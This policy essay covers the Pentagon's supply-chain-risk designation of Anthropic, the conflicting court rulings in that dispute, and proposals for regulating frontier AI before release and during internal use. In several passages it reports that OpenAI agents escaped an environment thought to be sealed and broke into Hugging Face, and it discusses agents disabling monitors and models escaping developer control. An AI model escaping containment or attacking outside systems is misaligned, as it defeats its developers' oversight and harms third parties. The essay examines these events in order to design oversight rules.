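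The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March and were narrower. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about sensitive military information systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The department justified them in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a black box "controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's terms, its growing hostility in the press and an occasion when one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

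On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That makes it hard to believe he considered the company a likely saboteur. The military also kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### Two courts and two statutes

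Anthropic sued on 9 March in California over the § 3252 designation and the two posts, and in Washington over the § 4713 designation. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in the California case on 26 March, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude".

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into installed models. A deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and Anthropic can replace it only by supplying a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by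 punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The department could have put more emphasis on the weaknesses of testing, but those weaknesses affect every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

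In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

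Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found that the department had "ample support" because Anthropic said it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work it considered authorised. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motive was irrelevant.

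The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains how the majority reached this result. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive. It also treated the department's procedural failures as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about a hearing, finding that the department had misunderstood the technology and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

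The difference between the statutes explains much of the conflict between the rulings, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But that difference does not fully explain why Lin found retaliation and the appeals judges rejected that claim.

The worry about refusals had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts, but it was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court's reading is still very broad, because almost every commercial model is trained to refuse some requests. If the developer's reasons don't matter, ordinary safety training could count as manipulation. A secretary would still have to decide to use the power, but the secretary may also be the customer who wants the safeguard removed.

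Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October brief that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also objected that Hegseth announced the decision four days before signing the formal determination.

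### The position at the end of 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the breadth of the ruling is a separate reason for the full court to review it.

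Unless the court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin found the wider bans illegal. A defence contractor could therefore use Claude for civilian customers but might have to use another model for its Pentagon work.

Other parts of the government continued to seek Anthropic's help. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited.

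### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI vendor, so a company that signed a contract afterwards would have had to accept "any lawful use" unless the department made an exception. His remark on 24 February suggests that Anthropic's competitors had not pressed for the same two prohibitions.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, so the memo is weak evidence of what the layer does.

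A technical safeguard can be stronger or weaker than a contractual one. If OpenAI's technical safeguard blocks only unlawful requests, it adds a check without denying the department anything it wanted. If it also blocks some lawful requests, it restricts the department much as Claude's training does, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to OpenAI too. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

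### What binds the department whichever model it buys

The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

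The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a special court's approval before agencies wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Executive Order 12333 governs what intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans. None of these limits depends on the vendor, but the government can change some of them much more easily than others.

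| Limit | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches | Courts interpret it; only a constitutional amendment can repeal it |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Wiretaps and similar collection inside the United States | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence agencies' collection and use of information about Americans | The president |
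| Directive 3000.09 | Development and use of autonomous weapons | The Defense Department |
| A vendor's usage policy | Uses the vendor will not support | The vendor, if the department accepts its terms |

Presidential memoranda on AI in national security also bind the department until a president replaces them. A 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration set out plans to use private companies' AI expertise for the public benefit. The Trump administration's memorandum calls for a "compute roadmap" to ensure national security agencies have enough computing power to run advanced AI, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. More computing power would let agencies use AI more widely, but it would not limit what they use it for.

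### The case for letting the government decide

Voters can remove a president, and Congress controls the military's budget and can investigate how it uses AI. Neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's chief executive. If every vendor had its own prohibitions, an officer who used three models might have to follow three sets of rules, and each vendor could change its rules when its contract came up for renewal.

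Prohibitions also need interpreting. The phrase "mass surveillance" does not specify how many people an agency may monitor, or whether searching a million travel records for one terrorist counts. A vendor that claimed the right to make the final decision would be judging an intelligence operation it knew very little about.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, presents the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can rely on.

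As an example of this uncertainty, Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. No army could accept having to phone a company in San Francisco for an exception when a base has two minutes to respond to a swarm of drones. Amodei has said that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. If Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions made the limits more intrusive than a fixed prohibition, which a commander could have planned around.

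These are good reasons for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms, but much weaker reasons for the designation. The department could have bought another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A vendor's terms come close to a veto only if no competitor will supply the same thing without them, and Hegseth said several competitors would.

### What a "lawful use" standard leaves open

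The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's two prohibitions would have barred very little that the department wanted to do. However, the law does not clearly forbid everything that the prohibitions covered.

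Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain long-term location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read the decision as applying to data it bought. For years, a shortage of analysts limited what an agency could learn from this data. An AI model could combine location records, shopping records and social media posts into individual profiles of several million people. Every purchase of data might be lawful, and the agency might not call the result surveillance.

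The laws of war apply to any weapon, but the specific American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. If the Pentagon relaxes that directive, a contract that permits every lawful use permits more. Anthropic's prohibition, by contrast, would have stayed in place until the company agreed to change it.

Guariglia (2026), of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, testified in June that the rapid spread of AI through the military and intelligence agencies raises doubts about whether they are meeting their existing obligations on transparency, accountability and civil liberties. Outsiders have few ways to check because much of the work is classified.

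A contract is a poor remedy for these gaps. It covers only one vendor's model, the department can avoid it by choosing another vendor, and Anthropic could not have detected a violation. Rules on bought data or autonomous weapons would last longer in a statute, which would also address the objection that nobody elected Anthropic to set them. Until Congress passes one, a vendor's refusal may be the only limit on some of these uses that the executive branch cannot change by itself.

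### The Brennan Center on use behind closed doors

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* on 5 October. In it, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Classified military work is a good example. A rule that takes effect on release can require Anthropic to test and describe a model before selling it, but it does not regulate what an intelligence agency does with the model afterwards.

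In an earlier analysis, the Brennan Center calls on Congress to set standards for classified testing and to establish who is in charge and accountable. A presidential order assigned this testing jointly to the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency. The government could learn from the tests how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, but Congress would not learn from them how the National Security Agency, which helps run the tests and also uses these models, uses those skills.

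## Proposals to apply rules before release

The United States once had a federal rule that applied while a model was still in training. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government if they were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

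The definition applied to models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters, so the definition would have treated them alike.

Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the order also set a temporary threshold of 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the Defense Production Act, companies developing models above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The government could thus learn that a dangerous model existed before anyone outside the company used it, which California's law still doesn't guarantee. The burden on companies was mostly paperwork, since they didn't need permission to continue training.

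The order was easy to undo because Congress had never put it into a statute. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would replace reporting with compulsory testing. It would cover developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, starting when they take steps to begin the training run. They would have to join an Energy Department programme of classified tests, including jailbreak attempts as skilled as those of a sophisticated attacker. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

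The bill defines "deploy" narrowly, so its ban on deployment doesn't cover in-house models. But the duty to take part applies whether or not a model is released, and a company that refused to cooperate over an in-house model would owe at least $365 million a year. This penalty makes the gap smaller than it first appears, although the ban would not stop staff from using the model.

The ban is also weak for released models because it depends on the developer's cooperation and not on the test results, so a model that failed every test could still go on sale. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis by MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk, presents the bill as a foundation for later rules and a way for the government to keep up with the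 technology.

The bill has no revenue threshold and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a large enough system, so a start-up that retrained an open model could face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions, which would cover both an agent that disables its monitor and a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The programme would need a much narrower definition to produce useful statistics.

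### A duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The negotiators included the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They also wanted to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and to let companies challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

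A design duty like this would start before release, and it would address a weakness in California's law, which mostly holds developers to promises they wrote themselves. But the proposed blocking power concerned releases, so a company could still have used a blocked model in-house unless the final text prohibited it. The negotiators also hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on the meaning of "reasonable", which the negotiators had not publicly defined. A flexible standard can keep up with new safety methods better than a fixed list, but a company might learn what the standard required only after losing in court. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. If the federal duty was vague or hard to enforce, the public could have less protection than before.

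### Emergency orders to stop in-house use

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, explicitly covers internal use. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments.

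*FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary for AI security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing auditors, and criteria for when a changed model needs further scrutiny. In California, the developer decides most of these matters. The bill's thresholds include spending as well as revenue, so it could apply to a start-up that had raised billions but had no revenue. The forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", but one with a powerful penalty.

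An emergency order works only if somebody notices the emergency. During the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so the secretary would have had no reason to issue an order. The earlier incident reports and audits may therefore be more useful than the emergency power.

Anthropic has drafted a competing bill with a much narrower power. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing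 their assessment.

The draft would bar every other federal body from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because the Commerce Department's unpublished order in June had led it to cut off Fable for nearly three weeks. A judge protects a company from arbitrary or political decisions, but a hearing takes time, which matters if the risk is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

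### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Testing begins when a developer decides to give CAISI access. The tests let the government independently assess capabilities such as hacking before the public gets them, but the agreements don't give CAISI the power to stop a release.

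Hatheway criticises this arrangement because CAISI describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government and concentrates on national security. She argues that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Her claim is too strong, since a developer may fix a flaw that government testers find. But a developer that disagreed with the testers could still go ahead with the release.

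Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make testing continuous and require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would have to give testers the access they need, so testing would no longer depend on the developers' consent. However, the audits would still come at the end of development.

A stricter release check can lengthen the period before release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. If a six-month review kept a model from customers but not from the developer's engineers, the engineers would have six extra months to use it to build a successor while outsiders couldn't examine it. The delay would reduce the public's risk from misuse of the first model but leave people less prepared for its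 successor.

### A waiting period, with dates

In November 2026 Wang proposed a fixed waiting period before a developer uses a new model in-house. The main advantage is that a date is easier to check than a judgement about risk. The right length depends on how long useful testing takes. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that, under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August, and spent three weeks actively evaluating it.

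If US law required a wait of 20 business days, a company with a model ready for its engineers on Monday 1 February 2027 could not let staff start work with it until 2 March. Presidents' Day, on 15 February, would not count as a business day. If the company still planned to release the model on 1 October, it would use it in-house for seven months instead of eight.

The calculation gets harder if the company retrains the model every week. If each version restarted the waiting period, the version from 8 February would become available on 9 March, and staff would always be about four versions behind. If retraining never restarted it, the company could wait once for a weak model, then retrain it into a much stronger one in April without waiting again. The law would need a test for substantial changes, such as the one the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would write.

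A waiting period achieves little unless someone tests the model during it and someone can extend it after a bad result. A regulator with access to login records and training logs could enforce the dates, but only if it knew the model existed. Registering a model when training begins would solve that problem with little extra work.

The wait itself means about a month of lost work per major model. A large developer can keep using its previous model in the meantime, but a small one may have nothing comparable. The wait would be hardest to justify for an urgent security fix, so a sensible law would let a developer install one without restarting the wait.

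### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period and can watch how it trains and uses its models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators on these terms, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators do not have to wait for a release or a quarterly summary, and they can see an in-house model that changes every week.

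An embedded evaluator with access to OpenAI's security alerts might have questioned the decision on 27 June to let a hacking test keep running, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research could examine the company's records only after the break-in.

Access alone would not have stopped the run. Evaluators also need someone to report to, and the developer must not be able to remove them for an unwelcome report. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can set these terms and change them later. A law could instead require access and let a regulator receive the reports, as with inspectors at nuclear plants. This would take up some of the developers' staff time and create a risk of leaks. The best evaluators might also be hard to find because most people with the relevant skills already work for AI companies.

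The White House accord that six technology chiefs signed in September is largely voluntary and has internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An auditor who visits once a year can check whether a company keeps its promises, but is less likely to catch a bad decision that staff make over a weekend.

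### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. Under such a rule, a developer would have to justify the next stage of training, much as a driverless-car company in California does for its road tests. The rule would apply earlier than any waiting period before internal use, and it would also cover models like the one that got limited internet access on 20 September while OpenAI was still training it.

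METR argued in 2025 for better forecasts of a model's abilities before training, along with earlier tests and stronger security throughout. A safety case could bring these together. At the start of a training run there is no finished model to test, so the case would rest mainly on forecasts and on how well the developer could contain a model that turned out to be more capable than expected. Later in the run, tests of saved copies of the model could replace some of the forecasts.

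For example, a developer might argue before training that its model will have no internet access and that staff can stop any job within a minute. If a saved copy of the model found a way onto the internet, that argument would have failed, and training should stop until the developer had repaired the containment and written a new argument. A capability threshold might not require a stop, because the model could have escaped without becoming more capable.

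If a developer judged its own safety case, it would be in much the same position as under its existing policy. A government reviewer would need rare expertise and would have to decide quickly, because leaving a large cluster of chips idle is expensive. The reviewer would also need access to the underlying tests, since a weak case could look convincing if it covered familiar risks at length but omitted the most important one.

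### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | When it applies | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | During training | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | From the start of training; ban at release | Energy Department | Not enacted |
| Senate duty of care | Design and release | Commerce Department and courts | No agreed bill |
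| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use and release | Commerce Department | Not enacted; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk from release or use | Federal judge | Private draft |
| CAISI testing | Before release, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Voluntary agreements |
| Waiting period | Before internal use | None yet | Proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuously | The developer | Voluntary promises |
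| Safety cases for training | Before training continues | None yet | Proposal |

The Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz now hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. The AI Risk Evaluation Act had not moved past the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

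Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked on the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is revising it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Other Democrats have their own bills, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act from Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (*AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, PYMNTS, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to oversee it.

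Democrats will control both chambers in January, but Trump has said that existing powers are adequate and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House, even if every Democrat voted for the bill. A modest law that Trump would accept therefore looks more likely than a strict one. AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

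### Objections to earlier rules

Rules that apply before release can slow safety research. Safety researchers need new models as much as product engineers do, and OpenAI's August restrictions delayed some of its alignment work. A waiting period could exempt a named group, who would study the model in isolation. Safety cases are harder to adjust in this way, because stopping training also delays the model that researchers want to study. But a short delay is less disruptive than an accident that forces a company to halt everything, as OpenAI had to do for 11 days in September.

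Developers also worry about trade secrets and theft. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department demand a model's code and weights, and each extra copy could be stolen. Government testers could avoid much of this risk by running their tests on the developer's computers. Secrecy is a weaker objection to reporting that a model exists and how much computing power it took, since neither fact would let a competitor copy the model.

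The burden on smaller companies depends mostly on the thresholds. Anthropic's June framework, on which its draft bill builds, would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those thresholds would exempt almost every start-up. The FRONTIER Act has lighter requirements for smaller frontier developers, but it requires transparency and incident reports from any company that trains a model past 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better balanced, because a small company with a very capable model can cause a large accident.

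Rules on internal use could also put American companies at a disadvantage or push work abroad. They reach only developers that work in the country, whereas a rule on sales also applies to foreign companies that want American customers. American companies might therefore wait a month to use a model while a Chinese competitor started immediately. This disadvantage is more serious than the risk of relocation, because a frontier laboratory is difficult to move. It needs specialised staff, data centres and chips that the United States controls. The disadvantage grows with the length of the delay, and reports and embedded evaluators would delay developers much less than a waiting period or a pause in training.

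The hardest objection is that experimenting with a model can be difficult to distinguish from using it. Engineers may test a coding model by giving it real work, then keep the code because it is good. A rule could apply when the model gets access to live systems, the internet or the code for its successor, regardless of the engineers' purpose. Regulators could check that access in the company's records, and researchers could still experiment freely in a sealed environment.

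The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in an environment that OpenAI thought was sealed, so a rule based on authorised access would have treated their work as an experiment until they escaped. Safety cases for training, and reports like those the 2023 order required, don't depend on when use begins, so they could cover such a test from the start if the developer had to assess the test's containment as well as the model's abilities.
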